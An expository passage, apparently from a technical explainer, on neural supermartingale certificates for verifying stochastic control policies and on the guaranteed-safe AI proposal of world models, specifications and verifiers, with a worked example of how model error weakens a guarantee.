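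A suitable function is rarely this easy to find by hand. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train the policy together with a neural network that serves as f. A separate program checks the network at each point of a fine grid, requiring a slightly larger fall than necessary to leave enough margin for the states in between. If a point fails, it goes into the training data and the process starts again.

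The margin depends on how steeply f can change. If f is 1 at the start, it must reach 1/(1 − p) in the forbidden states, which is 20 for p = 0.95 but a million for p = 0.999999. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by training the network to represent the logarithm of f, and reports verifying return probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent.

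### Proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

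A supermartingale that bounds the probability of failure is a small example of such a proof, and it shows why the words "relative to the world model" matter. The proof that the robot returns from distance 5 with probability at least 0.95 is correct for a model in which its distance doubles with probability 0.2. If the actual probability of doubling is 0.4, the robot returns with probability of only about 0.90.
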